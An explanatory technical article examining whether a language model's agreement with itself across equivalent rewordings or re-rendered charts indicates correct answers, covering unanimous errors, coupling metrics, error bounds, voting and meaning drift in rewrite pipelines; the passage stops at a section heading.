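# Agreement across equivalent inputs as evidence that a model's answer is correct

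## Why would a model's agreement with itself say anything about whether it is right?

A large language model generates text piece by piece, predicting each piece from everything before it. People often have no easy way to check a model's answers, since checking takes an expert, a reference work or a calculation. They can instead ask the same question several times, in forms that should not change the answer, and see whether the model's answers agree. Many methods treat this agreement as a sign of reliability, and some also use it to train models. Its value as a sign depends on how strongly agreement correlates with correctness, which can vary by model and type of question.

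### One chart and three sets of answers

Suppose a model is asked "What is the value for March?" about a bar chart of monthly sales. The correct value, from the data behind the chart, is 40. A program draws the chart eight times, changing the colours, font and plotting software but not the numbers, and the model answers once for each drawing. Three imaginary models might answer as follows.

| Set | The eight answers | Most frequent answer | Its share | Right? |
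|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40 | 8/8 | yes |
| B | 45, 45, 45, 45, 45, 45, 45, 45 | 45 | 8/8 | no |
| C | 40, 38, 45, 40, 35, 42, 40, 50 | 40 | 3/8 | yes |

Each drawing is a *rewrite*, a changed version of an input that should have the same correct answer. Reworded questions and slightly blurred photographs are also rewrites. Drawing the same data in another visual style is called *re-rendering*. The rewrites of one question, which all share one correct answer, form an *equivalence set*. K is the number of answers collected for the question, here eight. The *modal answer* is the one the model gives most often, and *agreement* is the share of the K answers that equal it. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) uses these notions to study charts that a program redraws. Agreement is *label-free* because we can compute it without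 a label, which is a known correct answer, so we don't need to know that March stands at 40.

The agreement figure depends on which answers count as the same. The table counts only identical numbers, but Khanbayov and Kurban accept any numerical reading within 5 per cent of the median. Under their rule, the 38 and the 42 in set C would count as matching the three 40s, raising agreement from 3/8 to 5/8.

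Set B has as much agreement as A and far more than C, although C's modal answer is right and B's is wrong. B is a *unanimous error*, a wrong answer that the model gives to every rewrite in the set. The more common such errors are, the less useful agreement is as evidence of correctness. *Coupling* is how strongly agreement and correctness go together for a given model on given questions. If a model mostly produced sets like A when it was right and scattered sets when it was wrong, the coupling would be strong and agreement would be a useful guide. Sets like B and C both weaken the coupling.

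### Asking again and asking differently

There are two ways to collect several answers to one question, and they can expose different kinds of guess.

*Resampling* means submitting the identical input again with randomness switched on. The model generates text piece by piece, computing a probability for every candidate for the next piece. The software can always take the most probable candidate, which should give the same text on every run, or it can draw candidates at random according to their probabilities. With random draws, a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will repeat that answer, but its answers will vary if it divides the probability among five. Resampling therefore reveals a guess when the uncertainty shows in the model's probabilities for that exact input.

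Rewriting a question changes the input, and the experimenter can turn off random sampling. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this so that any change in the answer comes from the wording and not from chance. This reveals answers that depend on incidental phrasing or style. A model may give one answer almost every time under the first wording and a different answer almost every time under the second. Resampling only the first wording would miss this, however many samples were drawn.

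In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give an example of how resampling differs from rewording, though with a model that is now several generations old. They asked it "Is 3691 a prime number?" three times, and it answered no each time, twice giving 7 and 13 as divisors and once 7 and 19. None of these divides 3691, which is prime. When they asked instead whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, the model correctly answered yes, and it also answered two other rewordings correctly. Its verdict stayed the same when the question was repeated but changed when the question was reworded. A survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), similarly divides consistency checks into those that compare repeated answers to one question and those that paraphrase the question.

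Unlike resampling, rewriting a question can unintentionally change what it asks or what the correct answer is. This change is called *meaning drift*. For example, rewording "Who first walked on the Moon?" as "Who first flew to the Moon?" changes the correct answer, so a model isn't wrong to answer differently.

### Knowledge survives rewording, but so does a misconception

The argument for treating agreement as evidence of correctness starts from the fact that most questions of fact or arithmetic have one right answer and many wrong ones. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more than faulty ones do. One of their problems asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile cycling trip, the first after 20 miles and the second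 15 miles before the end. The model's single most probable solution subtracted only the first stretch and gave 40. Two resampled solutions gave the correct answer, 25, one by subtracting both stretches from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20.

The same argument applies to questions of fact, but it depends on the model's knowledge instead of its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues assume that a model will give similar answers each time if it has the relevant knowledge, and will otherwise invent details that differ from one answer to the next.

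Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, named the premise and turned it into statements that a statistical test can reject. The most practical is that a correct answer is more similar to the other answers to its question than an incorrect answer is. Applying this requires no labels, since each answer is compared only with the others, although testing whether it is true does require them. Set C supports it, because each 40 matches two of the seven other answers, while each wrong answer matches none. Set B cannot test it alone because it contains no correct answer, but in a pool of many questions, its eight identical errors count against the hypothesis.

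A model can agree with itself and still be wrong. Suppose that the second model always reads the bar next to March, which is at 45. It will answer 45 whatever the colours, the font or the software. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define the corresponding case for resampling as a self-consistent error, in which every resampled answer means the same as the model's default answer and that answer is wrong. They suggest that these errors may come from widespread misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced by the supervised part of training, but they test neither explanation. Zhang and colleagues had already concluded that consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Set C illustrates the first point and set B the second.

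An analogy from *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) helps show which errors rewording can reveal. A teacher gives a child a word problem that comes down to 7 + 7, and the child gets it wrong. Either the child misunderstood the story or can't do the sum. If the teacher rewords the story and the child now says 14, the child can do the sum and was confused by the first wording. But a child who firmly believes that 7 + 7 is 15 will say 15 to every version, and will seem competent if the teacher checks only whether the answers agree.

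### From a test for bugs to a source of evidence

Researchers first used agreement to test models, and only later as evidence that an answer was correct. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed from software engineering the idea of testing a program by comparing its outputs on related inputs, which works even when nobody knows the right output. Their invariance test might swap one place name for another in a message to an airline and check that the model's judgement of the message's mood stays the same. A changed output counted as a bug, but passing the test did not show that the output was correct. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, applied the idea to facts, using 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, so that "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" should both lead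 to the same broadcaster. They scored *pairwise agreement*, the share of pairs of answers in a set that are the same (in set C, 3 pairs out of 28). They measured correctness separately, which was necessary because a baseline that always named the most common answer for a relation was perfectly consistent by construction but right only 23.1 per cent of the time. They also found that models were more consistent on facts that at least one pattern had drawn out correctly, an early sign that consistency and correctness were linked. A year later, Wang and colleagues used agreement to choose answers. They sampled 40 lines of reasoning per question, took the majority answer, and found that the majority's share of the vote was highly correlated with accuracy.

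### Three uses that ask for different things

The most cautious use of agreement is to decide when to abstain. A system answers if agreement reaches some threshold and otherwise declines or passes the question to a person. Wang and colleagues propose treating low consistency as a sign that the model has low confidence. This works only if agreement is higher on questions where the model's most common answer is right than on questions where it is wrong.

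With voting, the system runs the model K times instead of once and returns the most frequent answer. In set C, a single answer drawn at random is right three times in eight, whereas the vote is right. For voting to work, the right answer only has to be the most frequent one, and the system doesn't need to compare one question with another.

Srikanth and colleagues describe two models that each give the right answer to 80 per cent of all rewordings, on questions with two possible answers and five rewordings each. The first model gets either all five versions of a question right or all five wrong. The second gets four of the five right on every question. They measure the chance that a model gets two rewordings of a question both right or both wrong, which is 1 for the first model and 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 for the second. A majority vote across the five rewordings corrects all of the second model's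 errors but none of the first's. Agreement can't be used to choose which questions either model should abstain on, because it is the same for every question (5/5 for the first model, 4/5 for the second).

The third use is to make training labels without human answers, by treating the model's most common answer as correct and training the model to produce it. Wang and colleagues proposed this as future work, so that a model could give the more accurate answer in a single run, and other groups have since tried it. It is the riskiest of the three uses because training on a wrong answer can teach the model to repeat it, as would happen with the answer 45 in set B.

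### Putting a number on the coupling

Measuring the coupling requires questions with known answers. Suppose one model answers six such questions, eight times each. The first three rows repeat the counts of sets A, B and C.

| Question | Agreement | Modal answer right? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/8 | yes |
| 2 | 8/8 | no |
| 3 | 3/8 | yes |
| 4 | 7/8 | yes |
| 5 | 4/8 | no |
| 6 | 2/8 | no |

The usual summary is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Three right and three wrong answers give nine pairs. Question 1 scores higher than questions 5 and 6 and ties with question 2, for 2.5 points. Question 4 scores higher than 5 and 6 but lower than 2, for 2 points. Question 3, which was right but scattered, scores higher than only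 question 6, for 1 point. The total is 5.5 out of 9, an AUROC of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without question 2, the unanimous error, the right answer would score higher in five of the six remaining pairs, and AUROC would be 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every agreement value would leave it unchanged. *Expected calibration error* measures how closely the scores match the probability of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) helped to make it standard in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The metric groups questions into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of questions. With one bin for scores up to 0.5 and one for scores above, the six questions give gaps of 0.04 and 0.29 and an error of 0.17, mostly because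 the high scores exceed the share of right answers.

When a system may abstain, its *coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and its *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes such a system's performance with a curve of risk against coverage. In the toy table, answering every question gives a risk of 1/2. Requiring agreement of at least 7/8 halves coverage and lowers risk to 1/3. Requiring unanimity raises risk back to 1/2, because only two questions remain and the model's unanimous answer to one of them is wrong.

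## What does agreement measure, and when would it prove an answer right?

Agreement alone doesn't prove that a model's answers are right, although disagreement can prove that at least one is wrong. Suppose the drawings of the sales chart really are equivalent, so the correct value for March is the same in all of them. If a model answers 40 for one drawing and 45 for another, at least one answer is wrong, whatever the correct value is. If it answers 45 for both, they may both be right or both be wrong.

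### Disagreement sets a minimum error rate

The inputs in an equivalence set all have the same correct answer, so the number of correct answers can't exceed the count of the most common answer. The share of wrong answers is therefore at least 1 minus the agreement. In set C, agreement was 3/8, so at least five of the eight answers had to be wrong, and exactly five were. In set B, all eight answers agreed, so the minimum was zero, but all eight were wrong.

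When a model receives a rewrite of a question, chosen at random from all possible rewrites, it gives each answer with some probability. The largest of these probabilities is the *concentration*, written c below. The correct answer's probability, r, can't be larger than c, so the model's average error rate on the question, 1 − r, is at least 1 − c. For example, if no answer has a probability above 40 per cent, the model must be wrong at least 60 per cent of the time.

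Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) apply this logic to computer programs in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*. They ask a model for several programs that perform the same task and run them on the same input. If two outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, and showing this doesn't require a correct program. They call the probability of such a difference the model's incoherence on the task, and prove that it is at most twice the model's error rate. Each program is wrong with probability e, the error rate, so the probability that at least one of the two is wrong is at most 2e, and the probability that they differ can be no higher. If two programs differ on 10 per cent of inputs, the error rate is at least 5 per cent.

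The concentration gives a lower bound on the error rate at least as strong as the one from the rule for pairs. Suppose a model answers 40 half the time and 45 half the time. Two of its answers differ half the time, so the rule for pairs gives an error rate of at least 25 per cent. The concentration is 0.5, which gives an error rate of at least 50 per cent.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two standard collections of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. Differences between the programs exposed 69 per cent of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66 per cent on HumanEval. On tasks where they found no difference, the average error rate was still 19 per cent on MBPP, compared with 30 per cent over all tasks, and 5 per cent on HumanEval, compared with 11 per cent.

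*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), the extended version of the paper, gives results for each model, which vary widely. On HumanEval, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had an error rate of 21.4 per cent overall and 2.6 per cent on tasks where its programs never differed. For Claude 4 Opus, a much stronger model, the rates were 6.3 and 6.0 per cent. Matching programs were therefore good evidence of correctness for the Llama model but almost no evidence for Claude.

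Disagreement proves that at least one answer is wrong only if the question has a single correct answer, the inputs are equivalent, and the comparison treats answers like "40" and "40.0" as the same. Valentin and colleagues mention that some task descriptions in the benchmarks may be ambiguous. Two programs that follow different reasonable readings of an ambiguous description can disagree without either being wrong. The same can happen with reworded questions if the rewording changes the meaning.

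### Agreement estimates concentration, whatever the truth is

To work out what agreement estimates, Khanbayov and Kurban make the simplifying assumption that the K answers to a given question are independent random draws from one set of answer probabilities. As K grows, each answer's share approaches its probability. Agreement therefore approaches the concentration, and the modal answer approaches the model's most probable answer if no two answers tie for the highest probability.

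This calculation doesn't use the correct answer. If a correction to the sales records changed March to 45, set B would become right and set A wrong, but the agreement in both would still be 8/8. Agreement estimates only how probable the model's most probable answer is, while correctness depends on which answer that is.

At small K, agreement also overestimates the concentration on average. At K = 1, it is always 1. Suppose a model gives four answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so the concentration is 0.5. With K = 2, the two answers match with probability 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.34. Agreement is 1 when they match and 1/2 when they don't, so its average is 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.67, which is 0.17 above the concentration. Khanbayov and Kurban report that the excess for these probabilities is still 0.04 at K = 8. The excess arises because agreement is the share of whichever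 answer happens to come up most often, so luck raises it more than it lowers it. A threshold chosen with four answers per question therefore can't simply be reused in a system that collects sixteen.

Pairwise agreement doesn't have this bias. Any two answers match with probability equal to the sum of the squared answer probabilities, here 0.34, so the average over all pairs has that expected value at every K. The sum of squares is a different quantity from the concentration, c, but it always lies between c² and c, which are 0.25 and 0.5 in the example. It is at least c² because c² is one of its terms. It is at most c because replacing one factor in each square with c never lowers the sum, and the result is c times the total probability, which is 1.

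Even a unanimous set of answers leaves considerable doubt about the concentration. If a model has a concentration of 0.69, the chance that eight answers all match is about 0.69⁸, or 1 in 20. Eight matching answers therefore rule out only concentrations below about 0.69 at the 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out everything below 0.95 would take 59 matching answers. Valentin and colleagues use a similar formula to decide how many random comparisons of programs to run before concluding that differences are rare. In both cases the confidence applies to the model's consistency, so a consistently wrong model would pass.

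### Voting helps when the right answer is already ahead

The chance that a majority vote is wrong has a guaranteed upper limit if each answer is wrong with probability p below 1/2, independently of the others. The vote can go wrong only if at least half of the K answers are wrong, and the probability of this is less than e^(−2K(1/2 − p)²). Khanbayov and Kurban restate this result, which is related to Condorcet's jury theorem. If a single answer is wrong 30 per cent of the time, a vote of nine is wrong at most 10 per cent of the time, and a vote of 25 less than 2 per cent.

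The condition on p must hold for the question being asked. If there are two possible answers and p = 0.6, more votes make the result worse: a vote of nine is wrong 73 per cent of the time and a vote of 25 is wrong 85 per cent of the time. With many possible answers the condition is easier to meet, because the right answer only has to be more probable than any single wrong one, as set C showed.

Good accuracy over a whole collection of questions doesn't guarantee that the condition holds for each question. In an example from Srikanth and colleagues, a model gets either every rewording of a question right or every one wrong, and the condition fails on a fifth of the questions. The model's answers look independent on any single question, but over the whole collection, an error on one rewording of a question means the others are certain to be wrong too.

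Independence can also fail within a single question. If the same plotting software produces all eight drawings, any feature of its output that the model misreads affects all eight answers. Khanbayov and Kurban call their independence assumption an idealization because real collections of styles are finite and the styles in them resemble one another.

For numerical answers, systems often take the median of the K readings instead of the most frequent one. As K grows, the median settles on the middle of the model's own distribution of readings, and its remaining scatter shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The true value again plays no part in this. Suppose the true value for March is 40, any answer from 38 to 42 counts as right, and the model's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. If the curve is centred on 40, one reading is right about half the time, and the median of nine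 is right about 90 per cent of the time. If the model tends to read this chart too high, so that the curve is centred on 44, one reading is right 23 per cent of the time, but the median of nine is right only about 5 per cent of the time. With this bias, a single reading is right only when its scatter happens to offset the bias, which happens less often with the median because it has less scatter.

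Khanbayov and Kurban also point out that when K = 2, the median is the mean of the two readings. Readings of 40 and 50 give 45, which is wrong even if one of the readings is right.

### When high concentration does prove the answer right

A high enough concentration proves that the most probable answer is correct if the model's wrong answers are spread out enough. Let w be the probability of the most common wrong answer. All the wrong answers together have probability 1 − r. Khanbayov and Kurban call the errors *diffuse* at level L if the most common wrong answer holds at most 1/L of this total, so that w ≤ (1 − r)/L. They prove that when the errors are diffuse at level L, a concentration above 1/L means that the most probable answer is correct.

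If the most probable answer is wrong, it is the most common wrong answer, so c = w. By the condition, w is at most (1 − r)/L, which is at most 1/L because r can't be negative. So if the concentration is above 1/L, the most probable answer must be right.

When L = 1, the condition allows all wrong answers to be identical, as in set B. The threshold is then 1, which no concentration can exceed, so agreement cannot prove an answer right.

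With L = 2, the most common wrong answer makes up at most half of all wrong answers, so a concentration above 1/2 is enough to prove the most common answer right. The threshold can't be lower, because a model that splits its answers evenly between 35 and 45 when the correct answer is 40 has a concentration of exactly 1/2 and is always wrong.

With L = 3, a concentration above 1/3 is enough to prove that the model's most probable answer is right. Suppose a model answers 40 on 40 per cent of rewrites, and 35, 45 and 50 on 20 per cent each. It meets the condition, so 40 must be right, even though the model is wrong on 60 per cent of rewrites. The threshold therefore applies to the most common answer across many rewrites, and a single answer could easily be wrong.

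L is difficult to establish because it has to hold for the question at hand, and its value depends on which answer is correct. Suppose a model answers 45 on 60 per cent of rewrites, 40 on 20 per cent and 35 on 20 per cent. If 45 is correct, the wrong answers split evenly, so L can be as large as 2, and the concentration of 0.6 exceeds the threshold of 0.5. If 40 is correct, the wrong answers total 80 per cent and three quarters of them are 45, so L can be no more than 4/3, and the concentration falls short of the threshold of 0.75. Both possibilities fit the model's answers equally well, so knowing which value of L applies requires information about the correct answer that the model's answers don't provide.

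Khanbayov and Kurban propose measuring L on charts with known answers and using the resulting threshold on other charts. This works if the errors on every new question are at least as diffuse as the L that sets the threshold. The median L isn't enough, because about half of the questions will have a lower one. The medians they measured, on questions where the modal answer was wrong, were only 1.33 to 1.5. At L = 1.5 the threshold is 0.67, and eight matching answers just clear it because they indicate a concentration of at least 0.69. At L = 1.33 the threshold is 0.75, and clearing it with the same confidence takes eleven matching answers.

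### A thousand questions of three kinds

When a model gives the same answer to every rewrite of a question, how strongly that supports the answer depends on the mix of questions being asked. A hypothetical collection of 1,000 questions might contain three groups. For each of 600 questions, the model gives the correct answer on 95 per cent of rewrites and one particular wrong answer on the other 5 per cent. For each of another 300, it is equally likely to give any of five answers, one of which is correct. For each of the remaining 100, it gives one particular wrong answer on 95 per cent of rewrites and the correct answer on 5 per cent.

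A question from the first or third group produces eight matching answers with probability 0.95⁸, or 0.66. Guessing almost never does, so about 398 unanimous sets are right and 66 are wrong. Unanimous sets are therefore right about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the modal answers to all 1,000 questions.

| K | Unanimous sets | Of these, right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
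| 2 | 694 | 554 | 80% |
| 4 | 573 | 489 | 85% |
| 8 | 464 | 398 | 86% |
| 32 | 136 | 116 | 86% |

Raising K from two answers to eight removes the lucky guesses. Above eight, a larger K rejects known questions and misconceptions at the same rate, so a system that collects 32 answers per question uses four times as much compute as one that collects eight, keeps far fewer questions and is no more accurate. If the model gave its most common wrong answer on 99 per cent of rewrites instead of 95, unanimous sets would be right 81 per cent of the time at K = 8 but only 62 per cent at K = 32, because occasional differing answers would disqualify known questions faster than misconceptions.

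Requiring less than unanimity doesn't solve the problem. With a very large K, agreement approaches 0.95 for both known questions and misconceptions, and 0.2 for guesses. It always ranks known questions above guesses, but does no better than chance at separating known questions from misconceptions. The AUROC is 0.81, even though one in seven of the system's most confident answers is wrong. Khanbayov and Kurban note that it is mathematically possible for a collection to have agreement close to 1 while nearly every modal answer is wrong.

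If the numbers are swapped, so that the model consistently gives the right answer to 100 questions and the same wrong answer to 600, the pattern of matching and differing answers stays the same, but only 14 per cent of unanimous sets at K = 8 are right. No calculation that uses only this pattern could distinguish the two collections. An estimate of accuracy therefore needs an outside assumption, and earlier work on agreement differs mainly in which assumption it uses.

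### Estimating error rates from agreement

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), assume independence. They consider several classifiers, programs that each answer the same yes-or-no question about an input. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they have error rates e₁ and e₂ and are both wrong with probability e₁₂, they agree with probability 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂. If their errors are independent, e₁₂ equals e₁ × e₂, and the equation rearranges to

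2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Three classifiers give three such equations for three unknown error rates. Suppose the first and second agree on 74 per cent of inputs, the first and third on 66 per cent, and the second and third on 62 per cent. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.64, so 1 − 2e₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8, and e₁ is either 0.1 or 0.9. If e₁ is 0.1, the other two error rates are 0.2 and 0.3. If it is 0.9, they are 0.8 and 0.7. Platanios and colleagues exclude the second solution by assuming that every classifier does better than chance. The two solutions show the same ambiguity as the exchanged collection, where swapping right and wrong leaves every agreement unchanged.

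They tested the method on NELL, a system that learns facts from web pages. Its classifiers decide whether a phrase such as "Monongahela" names a river, each using different clues, such as the spelling or nearby adjectives. The formula for three independent classifiers was off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some of its estimates fell outside the range from 0 to 0.5. The classifiers' errors were far from independent, although NELL's designers had tried to make them so. On average, the rate at which two classifiers were both wrong differed from the rate expected under independence by about eight times that expected rate.

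Platanios and colleagues therefore added a method that allows the errors to be dependent. This leaves more unknowns than the equations can determine, so the method chooses the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as the agreement rates permit. Its estimates were off by 0.5 points with four NELL classifiers. On a second task, matching brain scans to passages of a novel, they were off by 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight.

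A later paper, *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023), argues that the formula for three independent classifiers is incorrect. The algebra above holds if the errors are independent over all inputs taken together, but classifiers can err independently among the rivers and among the non-rivers without meeting this requirement. Suppose that half the phrases are rivers, and two classifiers each independently miss 40 per cent of the rivers and make no other mistakes. Each has an error rate of 20 per cent, so independence over all inputs would make both wrong on 4 per cent of phrases. They are both wrong on 8 per cent because all their errors fall on the rivers.

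Rewrites of a question put to one model are a harder case than NELL's classifiers, because the same model, with the same misconceptions, gives every answer. In the collection of 1,000 questions, the model is wrong on 36.5 per cent of rewrites. If errors on two rewrites were independent, the model would answer both wrongly on 13 per cent of questions, but it does so on 28 per cent. A method that looks for the explanation in which errors are most nearly independent would tend to treat these shared errors as correct answers.

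Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, rely on *calibration* instead of independence, meaning that answers given with probability q are correct a fraction q of the time. They trained pairs of image-recognition networks on the same photographs, changing only random details of training, such as the starting values. Two networks that each have error rate e could disagree on anything from none of the new images to a fraction 2e of them. The measured disagreement rate was close to e. In one experiment, networks with different starting values were wrong on 33.7 per cent of test images and disagreed on 30.7 per cent.

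Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the full set of networks that such training could produce is, as a whole, calibrated. Among images that a fraction q of the networks label as cats and the other networks label as dogs, two random networks disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Calibration means that a fraction q of these images are cats. A random network is wrong on a cat with probability 1 − q and on a dog with probability q, so its error rate on these images is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

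The accuracy of disagreement as an estimate of the error rate depends entirely on the assumption, as the 1,000 questions show. Two random rewrites of the same question receive different answers 31 per cent of the time, somewhat below the true error rate of 36.5 per cent. In the exchanged collection, with 600 misconceptions, the answers still differ 31 per cent of the time, but the error rate is 81.5 per cent. The model isn't calibrated in either collection, and its calibration is much worse in the second.

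Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires the labels the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues concede this in the final version of their paper. The alternative is to assume that calibration on old data carries over to new data. But Kirsch and Gal found that the calibration of such collections of networks gets worse as their members disagree more, even on data like the training data, so the estimate is least reliable on the inputs where a warning would be most useful.

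One minus the disagreement rate is again the sum of squared probabilities. Kirsch and Gal call this the *predicted accuracy*, meaning how often the model would be right if the correct answers followed its own probabilities. In their example, the correct answer is A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, while the model answers A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. Its predicted accuracy is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, but its actual accuracy is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. Pairwise agreement among rewrites estimates the predicted accuracy, so it can differ from the actual accuracy by just as much.

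Using several models instead of one may avoid shared misconceptions, but only if the models differ enough. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, mathematically analyse debates in which language models see one another's answers and revise their own. They show that the debate can converge on the majority opinion if the models have similar abilities or give similar responses. Khanbayov and Kurban cite this work for how correlated errors affect voting. When voters tend to make the same mistake, a majority vote settles on it instead of correcting it.

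## How can agreement be measured when a rewrite is only assumed to keep the meaning?

Suppose a model gives one answer to seven rewordings of a question and a different answer to the eighth. The model may have been sensitive to the wording alone, or the eighth rewording may have changed the question's meaning, in which case the model was right to change its answer. We can't tell which happened from the answers alone, and the second explanation is a real possibility because another language model often writes the rewordings.

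Software testers face the same problem in metamorphic testing, which compares a program's outputs on related inputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni applied this method to language models in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), using rules such as "if one text paraphrases another, the outputs should match". They ran about 560,000 tests on three models, all now several generations old, and 18 per cent of the tests failed on average. They examined 937 failures by hand. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports that about 62 per cent of these were real faults and attributes the false alarms to the ambiguity of language. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing software, reports false-alarm rates from 0 to 70 per cent, depending on the kind of rewrite and the task.

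A false-alarm rate of 38 per cent means that faulty rewrites caused 38 per cent of the disagreements, not that 38 per cent of the rewrites were faulty. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 rewrites change the correct answer, and the model changes its answer correctly each time. If it also changes its answer on 10 per cent of the other 950, there are 145 disagreements, and 34 per cent of them are false alarms. A better model that changes its answer on only 2 per cent of the 950 produces 69 disagreements, of which 72 per cent are false alarms. The same rewrites therefore become a worse test as models improve.

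### Drift can create a coupling or hide one

Rewrites that change the meaning usually lower agreement. If one of eight rewordings is a different question with a different answer, and the model answers all eight correctly, agreement falls from 8/8 to 7/8 and pairwise agreement from 1 to 21/28. A majority vote would still return the right answer to the original question, but a system that accepts only unanimous sets would reject it.

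Drift in meaning can also hide an error. If "Who first walked on the Moon?" becomes "Who first flew to the Moon?" and the model still answers Neil Armstrong, agreement stays at 8/8. That answer is wrong for the new question, because the Apollo 8 crew flew there first.

Rewordings that change a question's meaning can make agreement look like a better or worse predictor of correctness, depending on which questions they affect. Suppose a model always gives the right answer to each of 60 short questions and always gives the same wrong answer to each of 40 long ones. Agreement is 1 on every question, so its AUROC for predicting correctness is 0.5. Now suppose that half of the long questions, and none of the short ones, have one faulty rewording that draws a different answer. Agreement falls to 7/8 on 20 of the wrong questions, and the AUROC rises to 0.75. The model is still fully consistent across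 equivalent wordings, so the increase comes entirely from the faulty rewordings. If they affected half of the short questions instead, the AUROC would be 0.25.

### The checks in one pipeline

Faghih and colleagues took questions from GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, reword the questions. Each prompt included an instruction not to change the meaning, along with either a tip about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as formal or inquisitive.

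A program then discarded near-copies. It counted the words that a rewording shared with the original, divided by the number of words in the shorter text, and kept only rewordings that scored below 0.8. "Who was the first person to walk on the Moon?" contains five of the six words in "Who first walked on the Moon?", so it would score 0.83 and be discarded. "Who first flew to the Moon?" would score 0.67 and be kept, although it is a different question. This step therefore ensures that the wording varies, but not that the meaning stays the same.

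Two further checks dealt with meaning. GPT-4.1-mini, now used as a judge, rated the two questions as interchangeable or not. A second model, trained to estimate whether one text follows from another, then scored the pair in both directions, and both scores had to be at least 0.75. Both directions are needed because a rewording that drops a condition fails in only one. For example, "The shop sold red lamps" implies "The shop sold lamps", but not the reverse.

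Finally, five people judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs asked exactly the same thing. They agreed with the pipeline on 98.0 per cent of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9 per cent from SimpleQA, 94.6 per cent from MATH-500 and 92.4 per cent from GSM8K. Drift was therefore almost four times as common in GSM8K's arithmetic problems as in TruthfulQA. Pooling the four collections could distort the coupling as described above. Here it would probably make the coupling look too weak, because all 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested were more accurate on GSM8K than on either TruthfulQA or SimpleQA.

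For GSM8K, a stricter version kept only rewordings that a second judge also accepted, and agreement with the human annotators rose to about 97.7 per cent. Of the two models tried as second judge, GPT-5.4-mini was much stricter. It kept an average of 4.37 of the original 8.44 rewordings per question, whereas GPT-5 kept 7.30.

Faghih and colleagues conclude that their main finding, that accuracy barely moves while individual answers often change, doesn't depend on the filter. For the best models, though, the filter changes the size of the effect. Their *mismatch rate* is the share of questions on which a model's result for the original wording differs from its majority result across all wordings. With GPT-5 as second judge, the rate fell from 3.09 to 1.98 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 2.66 to 1.35 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, but hardly changed for GPT-3.5 (12.70 to 12.77 per cent). This fits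 the calculation above, in which drift accounts for a larger share of the disagreements when a model rarely changes its answer.

GPT-4.1-mini had too many roles in this pipeline. It wrote the rewordings, judged them and was one of the models tested. It was also one of the four models that graded answers to the factual questions. If it misreads a question while rewording it, it may misread it the same way while judging and pass the faulty rewording. It may also handle its own phrasing better than other models do, which would make it look more consistent. It had the lowest mismatch rate on both sets of mathematics problems, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 came close on GSM8K, so these results don't establish whether it had an advantage. The stricter version adds a judge but leaves GPT-4.1-mini in its other roles.

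### A few faulty rewordings can affect half of the sets

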